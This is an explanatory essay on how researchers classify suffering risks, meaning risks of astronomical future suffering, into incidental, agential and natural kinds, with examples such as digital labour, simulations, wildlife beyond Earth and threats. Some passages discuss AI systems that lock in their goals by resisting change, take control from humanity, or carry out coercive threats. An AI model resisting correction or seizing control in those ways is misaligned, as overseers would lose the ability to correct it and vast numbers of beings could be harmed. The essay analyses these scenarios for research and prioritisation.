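# Classifying suffering risks and deciding which kinds to work on

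## What a suffering risk is and what a classification of them is for

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. The standard examples are set in a technologically advanced future. In one, a civilisation spreads to other star systems and runs its economy on vast numbers of computer-based minds that can feel pain. In another, a tyrant acquires machinery that lets him torment far more beings than any past regime could. A small group of researchers has written about such futures since about 2011. Most of them are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. They want to know how suffering on that scale could come about and, because very few people work on any of the possible routes to it, which ones to work on first. They usually sort the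 routes by whether the suffering is a by-product of some other goal, something an agent wants or uses, or a natural occurrence with no powerful agent behind it.

### How much suffering counts

In *S-risks*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Max Daniel (2017) defines an s-risk as a risk of "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", far more than Earth has seen in its history. Tobias Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, instead requires that the suffering exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

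*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines s-risks in its August 2019 version as risks of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" means significant relative to the expected future suffering that human action can influence. The published notes of Daniel's talk now open with this newer wording too, so both definitions appear on one page.

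The three wordings are equivalent for most scenarios, but not all. Daniel's threshold is higher than it looks, because past suffering includes hundreds of millions of years of animals starving and being eaten. Baumann's "current suffering" doesn't specify a period. If suffering continued at today's level for a hundred million years, the total would be enormous, even though suffering at any one moment would be no worse than it is now.

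Measuring a risk against expected future suffering has an advantage over using a fixed threshold. If only the total mattered, a large enough civilisation of happy people would exceed a fixed threshold through headaches alone, and hardly anyone would call that future a catastrophe. Daniel's definition also excludes this case, by requiring the suffering to be "severe". The relative measure has a drawback, though. Suppose expected future suffering is 100 units and event A would add 50, which makes A an s-risk. We then learn that an unrelated event B, which would add 10,000 units, has an even chance of happening. Expected suffering rises to about 5,100 units, A's 50 units are now about 1 per cent of it, and A stops being an s-risk although nothing about A has changed. Someone choosing what to work on might accept that, but it is awkward for classification, because the list of scenarios to classify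 would change with every new estimate.

A classification therefore works better with a fixed threshold of cosmically significant suffering, several orders of magnitude more than exists today. We can then use the condition about influence to rule out risks that aren't worth working on, as Baumann does. He separates s-risks we can influence from suffering in parts of the universe that nobody on Earth can reach, which he calls lamentable but not worth our effort.

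Factory farming is severe enough to count as a suffering risk, but its scope is too small. On severity, Daniel regards the life of a battery hen as bad enough that it would be better not to bring the bird into existence. On scope, farmers killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat from 1970 on, and about 70 billion a year by 2020, according to figures in DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. If the number of animals killed is a rough gauge, three orders of magnitude above today's level would be some 70 trillion a year. Nothing now happening on Earth could pass Baumann's test, because the test requires a multiple of the suffering now on Earth.

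The example still recurs in this literature as a precedent. Baumann (2017), in an earlier introduction to the subject, points out that most people who eat meat do not want animals to suffer, so technical capacity and indifference were enough to cause the suffering.

### S-risks, existential risks and extinction

Daniel took his terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's grid of risks in general. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) classifies a risk by its scope (how many it affects, from one person up to all future generations) and its severity (how badly it affects them, from imperceptible through endurable to crushing). Losing a hair is personal and imperceptible, while a fatal car crash is personal and crushing. Existential risks have at least crushing severity and at least "pan-generational" scope. They threaten to end intelligent life that comes from Earth, or to permanently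 and drastically destroy its potential for good.

Bostrom's axes also include, in brackets, a "cosmic" scope beyond pan-generational and a "hellish" severity beyond crushing, for states much worse than death. Bostrom says in a note that he will not explore these possibilities. Daniel's talk classifies s-risks as both cosmic in scope and hellish in severity, which is why he could call them the worst existential risks.

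That label needs a qualification, which Daniel himself supplies. Extinction alone would be an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk, because an empty universe contains no suffering. If an artificial intelligence (AI) displaced humanity and then ran huge numbers of suffering minds for its own purposes, that would be both. The disputed case is an s-risk that leaves humanity's potential intact. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay gives the hypothetical example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. Only one being in ten billion would be unhappy, so most people would say that future's potential survives, but the unhappy beings would outnumber all the creatures suffering today by many orders of magnitude.

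*Risks of astronomical suffering*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, counts s-risks as existential risks without this exception, on the grounds that they curtail humanity's potential. Whether that is right depends on what "potential" means. People who think a future fulfils its potential only if it is free of severe suffering will call every s-risk existential, while those who think enough happiness can make up for suffering will not. Philosophers have not settled the definition of existential catastrophe either. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys the candidates, including loss of potential and loss of expected value.

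The overlap has practical consequences. Building shelters so that some people survive a pandemic lowers the risk of extinction, but Daniel notes that, to a first approximation, it doesn't affect the quality of the future the survivors create. Althaus and Gloor compare such work to buying tickets in a lottery whose outcomes are all possible futures, including the terrible ones.

### Expected suffering, lock-in and digital minds

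Bostrom's grid leaves out probability, which would be a third axis. *Expected suffering* accounts for it by multiplying the amount of suffering in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, then adding up the results. In an invented example, one unit is the present level of suffering. A future with a million units has a 1 per cent chance and contributes 10,000 units. A future with a thousand units has a 50 per cent chance and contributes 500. The remaining 49 per cent goes to a future like the present, which contributes about half a unit. The total is roughly 10,500 units, and about 95 per cent of it comes from the future with a 1 per cent chance.

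If that 1 per cent were 0.01 per cent, though, the worst future would contribute only 100, less than the milder one. The ranking can depend on probabilities like these, which nobody has measured. Daniel warns against a related shortcut, which is to argue that because one should prevent the worst risks and s-risks are the worst risks, one should prevent s-risks. This argument leaves out how likely s-risks are, whether anyone can do something about them, and who is already trying.

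*Lock-in* is entry into a state of the world that then persists for a very long time. The leading example is an AI system that wins out over its competitors and protects its goals from change. DiGiovanni argues that such a system would have a strong reason to protect its goals, since it would evaluate any proposed change by its current ones. If those goals allowed mass suffering, the suffering could last as long as the system did. In Daniel's toy example, an AI guaranteed to shut down after a thousand years could still wipe out humanity, but it could not cause suffering that lasts for millions of years.

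Lock-in also affects whether anyone today can help. If the world may soon settle into one of several lasting states, people need only predict which state an action makes more likely. This addresses a common worry about far-future work, that later events will outweigh or reverse the effects of what people do now. DiGiovanni concedes that it may still be very hard to tell which of those states are dangerous.

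*Digital minds* are minds that run on a computer and might be able to suffer. Daniel gives the example of an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. A technician wants the uploaded copy of a woman called Greta to work as a household controller, but the copy refuses. He speeds up time for her, so that she goes through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. One victim does not make an s-risk, but software can be copied and the copies need no farmland, so a very large number of digital minds could suffer this way.

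Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10³⁴ human life-years for biological people and at least 10⁵⁴ for emulated brains. The inputs are rough guesses, and he made the estimates to show how much value extinction would destroy, but they apply whether the lives go well or badly. If digital minds can suffer, they could account for nearly all the suffering in a very bad future.

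Whether digital minds can suffer is an open question. Daniel holds that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for it in principle, while DiGiovanni calls the position controversial. Baumann adds that there is no reliable way to detect sentience in systems very different from human brains, so people might create such minds without noticing that they suffer. The concept of an s-risk does not depend on the answer, because settlers who carried wildlife to thousands of planets might cause one through hunger, parasites and predation, without any digital minds.

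### Why different moral views might care

Much of this work comes from people who hold some form of *suffering-focused ethics*, a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. On some of these views, suffering weighs more than happiness, so it takes a great deal of happiness to justify a little suffering. On stricter ones, no amount of happiness can justify the worst suffering. A related view, the Asymmetry, concerns only new lives: creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy one is at best neutral.

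Althaus and Gloor express the weight as an exchange rate, the amount of happiness that would make up for one unit of suffering. Suppose two people both expect the future to hold 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. If one would accept a unit of suffering for 10 of happiness and the other would require 1,000, the first will see the survival of civilisation as good on balance and the second will see it as bad, even though they agree on the facts. People also disagree about the expected ratio. Some prominent effective altruists put it at a million to one, according to Althaus and Gloor, who consider that far too high given how little anyone knows about the far future.

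Other moral views also give reasons to care about suffering risks, since nearly all of them count suffering as bad, other things being equal. DiGiovanni builds on this to argue from moral uncertainty that people who doubt their own moral theory might prefer a goal that most theories endorse to one that a single theory ranks first. Preventing extreme suffering is a good candidate for such a goal.

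A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, may still think s-risks so improbable that securing a flourishing future matters more. Moral uncertainty can also favour preventing extinction, because humanity must survive to keep thinking about what matters. DiGiovanni replies that in many futures with s-risks, nobody with humane values could still act on what they had learned, because either AI systems had taken control or settlers had scattered too far to coordinate. The reply seems fair if control is lost early. It is weaker against someone who expects humanity to keep control of its future, and it doesn't address the view that s-risks are improbable.

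### Where the term and the typology come from

The first substantial list of scenarios is in Brian Tomasik's essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011). Tomasik describes how settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, future scientists might run simulations containing sentient creatures, and large computations might contain "suffering subroutines", component programs similar enough to a brain's pain systems to suffer. He ends the list with "black swans", possibilities nobody has thought of.

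In later versions of the essay, Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70 per cent that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents. He presents this as his own judgement, and advises people who share his worry to bargain with supporters of colonisation rather than fight them. Althaus and Gloor credit him with essentially coining the term for these risks.

Daniel gave his talk on behalf of the Foundational Research Institute, then the only effective altruist organisation he knew of that focused explicitly on s-risks. The institute is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose stated goal on its *Research* page is to address worst-case risks from advanced AI. Another organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering, publishes Baumann's typology, which he wrote in 2018 and revised in 2022. DiGiovanni's guide uses the typology's three classes: incidental, agential and natural.

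### What a classification has to do

A list like Tomasik's is a good start, but it covers only the risks its author thought of. Classes defined by cause can also cover mechanisms that nobody has imagined yet. If suffering occurs on an astronomical scale, either some agent wanted or used it, it was a side effect of something an agent was doing, or no powerful agent was involved. Baumann includes "unknown" s-risks in all three classes.

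A classification should also separate cases that call for different remedies. Suppose a trillion digital minds are suffering in a data centre. If their owners never realised that the programs could feel anything, a reliable test for sentience might end the suffering. If a hostile power is tormenting them to extract a concession from somebody who cares about them, the test is useless, because the tormentor already knows they can suffer. A way to make such threats ineffective might help instead. If the person in charge enjoys their suffering, action was needed before he took charge.

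Baumann also mentions dividing suffering risks by who suffers (humans, other animals or artificial minds) or by whether anyone has thought of the scenario yet. The victims in the data centre are the same in all three versions, so dividing by victim would group together cases with quite different remedies. It is still useful for showing which beings people are likely to overlook.

The last use of a classification is to correct for *availability bias*, the tendency to treat an example that comes easily to mind as more typical than it is. A reader who has just read about Greta will tend to picture s-risks as cruelty to uploaded humans. Someone who thinks first of twentieth-century dictators may conclude that s-risks require evil intent, and then dismiss them because evil on that scale is rare. Daniel thinks such intent accounts for only a tiny part of the problem.

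The bias can distort a person's estimate of the total risk as well as the relative weight they give to each kind. To use invented figures again, if ten unrelated routes to an s-risk each had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be a little under 10 per cent, yet a person who considers each scenario separately might dismiss all ten. (The total would be lower if the routes shared a cause.) Baumann's remedy is to sketch many scenarios briefly without dwelling on any of them.

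He offers his examples as informed guesses. He does not claim that they are the most likely s-risks, and he allows that together they might account for only a small fraction of all s-risks. Medieval scholars could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb, and he does not claim to be better able to predict the future.

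## How to assign a scenario to a class

Baumann explains his three classes mainly through examples, so someone with a new scenario has to work out which examples it resembles. This can lead them to choose the wrong class. Asking two questions in order is usually enough to identify the right one.

1. *Cause.* Does the action of a powerful agent bring the suffering about? The agent can be a person, a government, a company or an AI system, or many of them together. If there is no such agent, the s-risk is natural.
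2. *Purpose.* If there is one, does it aim at the suffering, either for its own sake or as a means to something else? If so, the s-risk is agential. Otherwise it is incidental.

The word "powerful" comes from Baumann. Without it, much of the suffering in the wild would no longer count as natural, because a fox that kills a rabbit is also an agent of a kind.

### A test for purpose

The question about purpose is harder, since agents don't always reveal what they want. The following test can help in applying Baumann's definitions, though it is not his own. Would the same acts serve the agent's purpose equally well if they caused no suffering and everyone concerned knew this? If so, the suffering is incidental; if not, it is agential.

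The condition about knowledge is there because of bluffs. A hostage-taker who torments lifelike puppets may get his ransom if the family believes the puppets feel pain, but his threat fails once the family knows the truth. His plan depends on suffering, real or believed, unlike a farmer's plan to sell eggs.

The simpler test of whether the agent would prefer a painless alternative doesn't separate the classes. Baumann describes the agents behind incidental s-risks as either indifferent to the suffering or unwilling to make the sacrifices required for an alternative they would prefer in theory. Most extortionists would also prefer a painless alternative, in which the victim gives in at once. DiGiovanni notes that AI systems in a conflict might cause harm as a tactic even if none of them wanted harm for its own sake.

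Suffering that an agent foresees can still be incidental. Factory farmers know that their animals suffer, but the suffering itself doesn't benefit them. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of 1,725 risks extracted from earlier work, counts a risk as intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. A company that knows its digital workers are in pain would cause intentional harm by that definition but incidental harm by Baumann's. Anyone who counted the repository's "intentional" entries as agential risks would therefore overestimate how common agential risks are.

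Here are the answers for eight scenarios. (Terraforming means altering a planet so that life from Earth can live there.)

| Scenario | Does a powerful agent's action cause the suffering? | Would the acts serve the purpose equally well without it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced digital labour | Yes | Yes, the owners want the work | Incidental |
| Research simulations | Yes | Yes, unless the research is about suffering | Incidental |
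| Violent entertainment with sentient characters | Yes | For players who only want a convincing fight | Mostly incidental |
| Wildlife spread by terraforming | Yes | Yes, the settlers want living landscapes | Incidental |
| Wildlife already on other planets | No | Does not arise | Natural |
| A sadistic dictator | Yes | No, he wants the pain | Agential |
| A threat carried out in war | Yes | No, the threat works through the suffering | Agential |
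| An AI with a mistaken idea of happiness | Yes | Depends on what exactly it aims at | Unclear |

The first seven answers agree with Baumann or DiGiovanni, or with both where both discuss the scenario. DiGiovanni counts the eighth as agential.

### Scenarios that belong to more than one class

Several of these labels cover more than one kind of act. Forced digital labour is the standard example of an incidental s-risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes "digital slavery" as a case where an efficient solution happens to involve suffering. DiGiovanni also treats the suffering of slavery as unintended, but makes an explicit exception for corporal punishment. The same exception should apply to digital workers. If an owner punishes them to keep them working out of fear, that part of the suffering is agential because the pain is a means.

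Pain as a training signal is harder to classify. Baumann suggests that learning might be more efficient with negative reward signals, and that sufficiently complex learning systems might suffer from them. He classes this as an incidental s-risk. That is correct under the test if the signal could change the system's behaviour without hurting. If it works only because it hurts, the developer is using suffering as a means, as the slaveholder with the whip did. Nobody knows which is true of future learning systems. Baumann's choice is still the sensible default, because the developer, unlike the slaveholder, isn't trying to intimidate anyone and would have no reason to refuse a painless signal that worked equally well.

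Research can also be either incidental or agential. A civilisation might simulate the evolution of life on many planets to predict what its neighbours will be like. It needs the simulated animals to behave accurately, but the forecasts would be just as useful if the animals felt nothing, so any suffering is incidental. A laboratory that creates minds in order to study agony needs them to suffer, so its work is agential by this test, even if the people who run it are kind. Baumann puts suffering "instrumental for information gain" under incidental s-risks without making this exception.

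The class of an entertainment scenario depends on whether the audience wants real victims. Baumann points out that violence in today's games and films is victimless because it is fictional, and he lists gladiator fights and public executions as precedents for entertainment with real victims. People who enjoy fictional violence would presumably be content if game characters never felt anything, so they would lose little under a rule against sentient characters. Someone who wants real victims would try to get around the rule. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) discusses games with sentient characters alongside the eternal torture of criminals, under the heading of technologies that enable cruelty. That grouping fits an audience that wants real victims better than it fits ordinary players.

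War can also involve both incidental and agential suffering. Baumann includes large-scale war among the agential s-risks, partly because of what the combatants themselves would suffer. But a general who wants territory gains nothing from wounded soldiers' pain itself, so that suffering is incidental. The massacre of a hated minority in the same war is agential, and so is torture meant to force a surrender. Someone sorting scenarios should therefore classify the acts within a war by their purpose, rather than the war as a whole.

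### Wild animals, by action and by omission

Baumann classes animal suffering on a terraformed planet as an incidental s-risk, because settlers put the animals there. This is the case people are most likely to misplace, since the animals would suffer from hunger, disease and predators, as they do on Earth, without anyone tormenting them. Whether an s-risk is natural depends on how the suffering came to exist. Starving deer would be a natural s-risk on a planet where deer evolved, an incidental one on a planet that settlers stocked with deer or in a simulation of such a planet, and an agential one if a sadist stocked the planet to watch them starve.

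The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. To help animals that already live on other planets, somebody has to travel there, on what the philosopher David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions". To prevent suffering from terraforming, settlers have to avoid bringing life to lifeless planets, or travel less. Tomasik gives several reasons to think that travel would do more harm than good. There may be many more planets that could support life than planets that have it. Life from Earth is known to include sentient animals, while most life elsewhere would probably resemble bacteria or plants. And it is easier to send small capsules that seed life than probes that can look after it. Someone who treated these as a single problem of "wild animals in space", and supported expansion to solve it, could increase total suffering. DiGiovanni proposes making future settlers more willing to help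 the animals they find, without making settlement itself more likely.

If wildlife exists on other planets, its suffering is already happening, so "risk" is an odd word for it. Baumann concedes this in a note and says he means the risk that people won't do what they could to reduce it. Natural s-risks are then partly risks of failing to help. DiGiovanni lists three reasons why a future civilisation might fail to help: it might not care, it might have other priorities, or it might expect any intervention to do accidental harm. The first two are very close to Baumann's description of the agents behind incidental s-risks. A civilisation could have the same attitude to its digital workers and to the animals on a distant planet, but only the workers' suffering would be incidental, because the civilisation created the workers.

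An AI-generated abstract attached to the first version of Baumann's typology (December 2018) lists "action and omission" as a separate way to divide s-risks, but the 2022 revision has no heading for it. The distinction is worth keeping because it shows that persuading powerful agents to care could reduce both natural and incidental suffering, whereas persuading them to stop doing something helps only with suffering they cause.

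Many people also give the distinction moral weight and hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?* summarises a paper that defends helping wild animals against critics who raise this objection. Its author replies that the distinction doesn't rule out action when the problem is severe and intervention seems likelier to help than to harm. One can sort scenarios without settling that dispute, because the question about cause requires only a factual difference between starting something and failing to stop it.

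Even the factual difference can be unclear. Suppose a civilisation sends microbes to a lifeless planet, and animals evolve there half a billion years later. Their suffering is incidental despite the delay, because an action caused it. Now suppose a government bans all landings on inhabited planets because its voters think nature should be left undisturbed. The government didn't create the suffering there, but if rescuers were ready to go, the ban causes whatever suffering they would have ended. That portion is arguably incidental too. Tomasik expects environmentalists to object to interference with habitats on other planets, so such a ban isn't far-fetched by the standards of this subject.

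### Threats, and why "malevolent" is narrower than "agential"

A threat that someone carries out is agential even if nobody involved values the suffering. Suppose one side in a war warns that it will torment a billion digital minds unless the other side yields. If the other side refuses and the torment begins, the suffering may be useless to everyone, so it could be mistaken for a by-product. DiGiovanni remarks that conflict between AI systems can lead to outcomes that are worse for all parties after the fact.

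The purpose belongs to the whole plan, so it is a mistake to look only at the last step. The plan was to make the prospect of suffering so bad that the other side would give in, and it could not have worked if both sides had known that the minds felt nothing. The conclusion also holds if a machine carries out the threat automatically after the people who set it up have died or changed their minds.

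Misclassifying a threat as a by-product suggests the wrong remedy. Persuading people to care more about digital minds should make careless treatment rarer, but it may also make threats to harm those minds more effective. Sotala and Gloor similarly warn that if an AI system has the goal of reducing suffering, rival systems could have an incentive to create suffering to coerce it.

Executed threats are one reason not to use "malevolent" as another word for "agential". *Malevolence* is a disposition to harm others or disregard their welfare, which psychologists study through traits such as sadism and psychopathy. Baumann calls such traits in powerful people a key factor that makes agential s-risks worse. He also lists hatred between groups, vengeance and escalating conflict, none of which requires an unusual personality. According to DiGiovanni, a wish to increase suffering indiscriminately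 is rare, but people commonly feel that those who break fundamental moral or social norms deserve to suffer, even beyond what would deter or reform them. An electorate of ordinary people, none of them sadists, could cause an agential s-risk if they held that belief and had the technology to keep prisoners alive for a million years.

A malevolent person can also cause suffering that isn't agential. For example, a psychopathic factory owner may disregard his workers without wanting them to suffer. The class depends on the role that suffering plays in what a person does, not on the person's character. Keeping malevolent people out of power wouldn't prevent all agential s-risks, because they don't all come from such people. Most threats and most popular vengeance would remain.

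### An AI with a mistaken idea of happiness

DiGiovanni counts *near misses* as agential s-risks. In a near miss, an AI system almost has the intended values, but an error makes it produce suffering. His main case is an error that makes the system want to increase the suffering it was supposed to reduce. Under the test, this case is agential because acts that caused no suffering would be useless to the system, even though it feels no hatred and its designers meant well.

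DiGiovanni also mentions an AI that cares about minds but has a flawed conception of happiness, and so could "intentionally maximize the number of minds in states of suffering". Whether "intentionally" is right depends on what the AI has learned to aim at. Suppose it learned to recognise happiness by smiling faces, and it fills a planet with people whose faces are fixed in a smile while they are in agony. Smiles without agony would satisfy it equally well, so the suffering is incidental. Suppose instead that it aims to produce a particular pattern of brain activity, which it takes for joy but which is really pain. The same result without the suffering is then impossible, because the pattern is the pain. We could say that the AI aims at suffering, since that is what the pattern is, or that it aims at happiness and is mistaken, just as a man who drinks from the wrong bottle does not aim to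 poison himself. The test doesn't show which description is right.

Sotala and Gloor's category of *flawed realisation* is similar and also includes both incidental and agential risks. They consider an AI that learns human values from history, including values that later generations reject. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams. An AI that inherited this priority would permit pain to preserve propriety, so the suffering would be incidental. Sotala and Gloor add that the AI might instead learn the human tendency to celebrate cruelty or glorify suffering, in which case the suffering would be agential.

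It therefore seems best to label near misses separately and put each one in whichever class fits. Classing them all as agential suggests remedies that suit dictators and extortionists, such as keeping certain people out of power, but these don't address an error in training. A cheaper painless method might solve the problem of digital labour, but it wouldn't help with an AI that mistakes pain for joy, because that AI isn't trying to save money. A page on near misses on Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering, notes that in some of these situations, promoting one's values more successfully makes the future worse by those same values.

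### Where authors put indifference

In its short profile of s-risks, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours credits its three kinds to the Center for Reducing Suffering, which published Baumann's typology. But it defines the agential class more broadly than Baumann does, including harm by a powerful actor with "feelings of hatred or indifference to other groups", and it counts other species and other forms of sentient life among those groups. Baumann considers indifference typical of incidental s-risks.

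The profile doesn't apply its own definition consistently. It gives factory farming as a precedent for incidental s-risks, even though few practices show more indifference to other species. Indifference to a group may be morally worse than ordinary carelessness, because the powerful have decided that the group doesn't count, but it doesn't make the suffering useful to them. The measures that work against indifference (moral persuasion, cheaper alternatives, legal protection) are also mostly different from those that work against hatred.

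The choice greatly affects any comparison between the classes. To use invented figures, suppose that indifferent producers account for 70 of every 100 units of expected suffering, cruelty and threats for 20, and everything else for 10. The agential share is 20 per cent on Baumann's definitions, but could be 90 per cent on the wording of 80,000 Hours. Anyone comparing two people's estimates of agential and incidental risk therefore needs to check how each person classified indifference.

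The taxonomy in *TASRA* (2023) avoids the dispute by giving indifference its own type. It uses a decision tree to sort AI's harms to society into six types, five of which depend on what the technology's creators intended and whether the technology serves those intentions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the six as diffusion of responsibility, harms "bigger than expected", harms "worse than expected", wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation and state weaponisation. This separates a company that didn't know its programs could suffer from one that knew and carried on. Baumann puts both in his incidental class, which he subdivides by motive into economic productivity, information and entertainment. The distinction in *TASRA* is often more useful for choosing a remedy, because a company that didn't know needs a way to detect sentience,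 while one that knew needs a reason to stop.

*TASRA* includes diffusion of responsibility partly to catch harms that its other five types might miss. Baumann's scheme has no class for this purpose, but his incidental class can include harms that no single agent chose. For example, Sotala and Gloor suggest that if anxious minds turned out to be more productive than happy ones, competition could force every employer to run anxious minds or go out of business, even if all of them disliked doing so. That suffering would be incidental because the employers would jointly cause it without aiming at it.

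### Other ways to divide s-risks

Baumann also mentions other axes, each of which can apply to scenarios in any of his three classes. One is who suffers, where his examples mostly concern animals and artificial minds, which he expects to be more neglected. Identifying who suffers helps in judging how easily the suffering can be detected, since a starving deer shows its distress and software may not.

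Another question is whether anyone can influence the outcome. Baumann counts an s-risk as influenceable if somebody could in principle prevent it, however hard that would be in practice. The universe's expansion puts distant regions permanently out of physical reach. But Baumann adds in a note that, on some theories of rational choice, a decision made here can count as affecting those regions if beings there reason in similar ways, because the two decisions are correlated. How much suffering lies beyond influence therefore depends partly on which theory of rational choice is right.

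Unknown s-risks might include motives for cruelty that no human has had, or vast natural suffering that already exists in a form nobody suspects. Distinguishing unknown s-risks from known ones matters when people plan for surprises, but it doesn't help them recognise a particular scenario.

Tomasik's 2011 list divides the subject differently. Apart from "black swans", its headings (wild animals, simulations and suffering subroutines) name the technology or the victim, so they show what would have to exist before the suffering could occur, which can help in judging timing. Tomasik notes that terraforming is estimated to take at least thousands of years, and he expects human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred at most, so digital minds may become the larger concern before any planet has been terraformed. By Baumann's definitions, though, those three headings all cover mainly incidental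 suffering. None of them is for suffering that somebody wants, so cruelty and extortion would have to go under "black swans".

Sotala and Gloor separate suffering that a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than humans, could prevent from suffering that it could cause. The first group includes the competition among employers described above and cruel people using new technologies. A superintelligence could stop both if it had suitable values and became the world's single highest authority. The second group consists of suffering subroutines, flawed realisation and *mind crime*, which is the mistreatment of sentient beings inside an AI's simulations.

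This division bears directly on whether building a superintelligence would make s-risks more or less likely, a question that Baumann's classes leave open. But mind crime includes scenarios from more than one of those classes. An AI that simulates people to study their psychology causes incidental suffering. One that mistreats simulated people to extort something from a rival causes agential suffering. Sotala and Gloor also count as mind crime a case where an obedient AI gives every living human a planet or galaxy to rule without restrictions, and some of the rulers turn out to be cruel. The remedies would be concern for simulated minds in the first case, protection against threats in the second, and limits on what rulers may do with their planets or galaxies in the third.

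*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) sorts scenarios by who is in control and with what values. Its categories are human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI whose values differ from ours, and uncontrolled AI that faithfully follows flawed human values. Policymakers may find this convenient, since laws against misuse target a human culprit and rules for AI developers don't need one. It also draws attention to AI that does what society wants and expands factory farming, a case that people who worry only about disobedient AI can miss. However, suffering as a by-product appears in all three categories, and one entry in the last, "artificial/digital suffering, as a by-product or conflict strategy", combines two of Baumann's classes. The list also extends beyond s-risks to unemployment and addictive products, which are serious but nowhere near astronomical in scale.

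None of these schemes shows how the suffering compares with whatever happiness exists alongside it. For that, Sotala and Gloor propose three overlapping types of outcome:

- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of a huge population suffers terribly at some point, and that fraction alone accounts for far more suffering than all of Earth's history.
- In a *net suffering outcome*, people whose lives are mostly miserable outnumber people whose lives are mostly happy at some point in time.
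- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, the miserable outnumber the happy across everyone who will ever live.

A future with a thousand years of mass slavery followed by a million years of well-being might belong to the first two types but not the third. Sotala and Gloor think that a classical utilitarian could accept such a future if the later happiness were impossible without the early suffering, but would always want to avoid a pan-generational net suffering outcome. That judgment would be the same whether the suffering was incidental, agential or natural.

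## Suffering that nobody intends, as a by-product or in nature

Nobody has to be cruel for an incidental s-risk to happen, but several things must be true at once:

- The beings involved can suffer.
- Someone gains by creating them or using them.
- Getting the same benefit without the suffering costs more, or nobody knows how to do it.
- Nobody with power pays that extra cost or makes others pay it.

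The suffering must also reach an astronomical scale. Factory farming meets the four conditions above but not this one.

To estimate how likely a scenario is, one multiplies the probabilities of the conditions, taking each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Four conditions at 50 per cent each give about 6 per cent. But the conditions can share a cause. People who don't believe that software can suffer won't look for painless software, and won't pay for it if somebody else finds it. Suppose digital workers have an even chance of being able to suffer and an even chance of being profitable. Suppose also that, because of such disbelief, it is 90 per cent likely that nobody sells an equally cheap painless version and 90 per cent likely that nobody pays extra for one. The result is then about 20 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

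Baumann and DiGiovanni describe four main mechanisms between them. The table applies the conditions to each.

| Mechanism | The beings can suffer | Someone gains | The painless way costs more | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap production | Clear for animals and people, unknown for software | Meat, labour, computation | Better conditions or redesigned minds cost money | Buyers choose the cheapest product |
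| Experiments and simulations | Only if a simulation is detailed enough | Knowledge and better forecasts | Removing the pain makes the results less accurate | Researchers put accuracy first |
| Entertainment | Only if game characters can feel | More lifelike opponents | Unfeeling characters are less convincing or dearer | Studios and players don't know or don't care |
| Wildlife beyond Earth | Clear for many animals | Living landscapes, or a wish to spread life | Caring for the animals is expensive | Settlers let nature take its course |

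### Cheap production

Slavery and factory farming, the usual precedents, show that all four conditions can hold for generations, even where many people object to cruelty. By DiGiovanni's figures, the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose about sevenfold between 1970 and 2020. The human population roughly doubled, so the number of animals per person more than tripled. Part of the rise reflects a shift from cattle to chickens, which yield less meat each. The world also grew much richer, and buyers mostly spent the money on more meat rather than on better conditions for the animals.

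What this implies for digital workers is less clear. Farmers can't remove a hen's capacity for pain, but a software developer might be able to design workers without one. According to DiGiovanni, an s-risk from forced digital labour is unlikely by default if it is very easy to design digital workers that suffer little or not at all, but if it is hard, some owners won't have a strong enough incentive to do it.

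The abolition of slavery might suggest that people would eventually abolish digital slavery too. DiGiovanni attributes slavery to a lack of moral consideration for the victims, but refers readers to the philosopher William MacAskill on how far moral attitudes, as opposed to economic incentives, brought about or delayed abolition. Convincing people that software can suffer might be enough to protect digital workers if moral change was the main cause of abolition, but it might not be if abolition had to wait until slavery became less profitable. Slaves could also describe what was happening to them and rebel, which a program may be unable to do.

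Competition could make it hard for employers to treat digital minds kindly. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that anyone with enough hardware can copy software very quickly. If producers keep adding copies until an extra copy earns only what it costs to run, wages fall towards the price of hardware and electricity. An employer in such a market might go bankrupt if its costs were 1 or 2 per cent higher than its competitors', even if the economy were enormously rich. They also expect pressure to delete "obsolete" minds and run newer versions on the same machines. Companies already replace old software this way without harming it, so they might continue after the software had become sentient.

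### Experiments, simulations and games

Today's simple computer simulations probably contain nobody who can suffer. DiGiovanni is concerned with much more detailed ones. The added detail could give a civilisation better forecasts, but it might also reproduce the workings of animals so faithfully that the simulated animals are sentient and can suffer. Researchers who removed the pain would change how the animals behave and so spoil the forecast.

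It is unclear whether anyone would need simulations detailed enough to contain suffering. Meteorologists forecast the weather without simulating individual molecules, and a civilisation might predict its neighbours' behaviour well enough with a rough model. Rough models also need far less computing power, so the economic incentive probably favours less suffering, whereas in farming it favours more. This makes the scenario less likely but doesn't rule it out, because it wouldn't take many detailed simulations to cause suffering on a vast scale. If a simulated Earth contained as much suffering as the real one, a thousand of them running at once would exceed the present level by three orders of magnitude.

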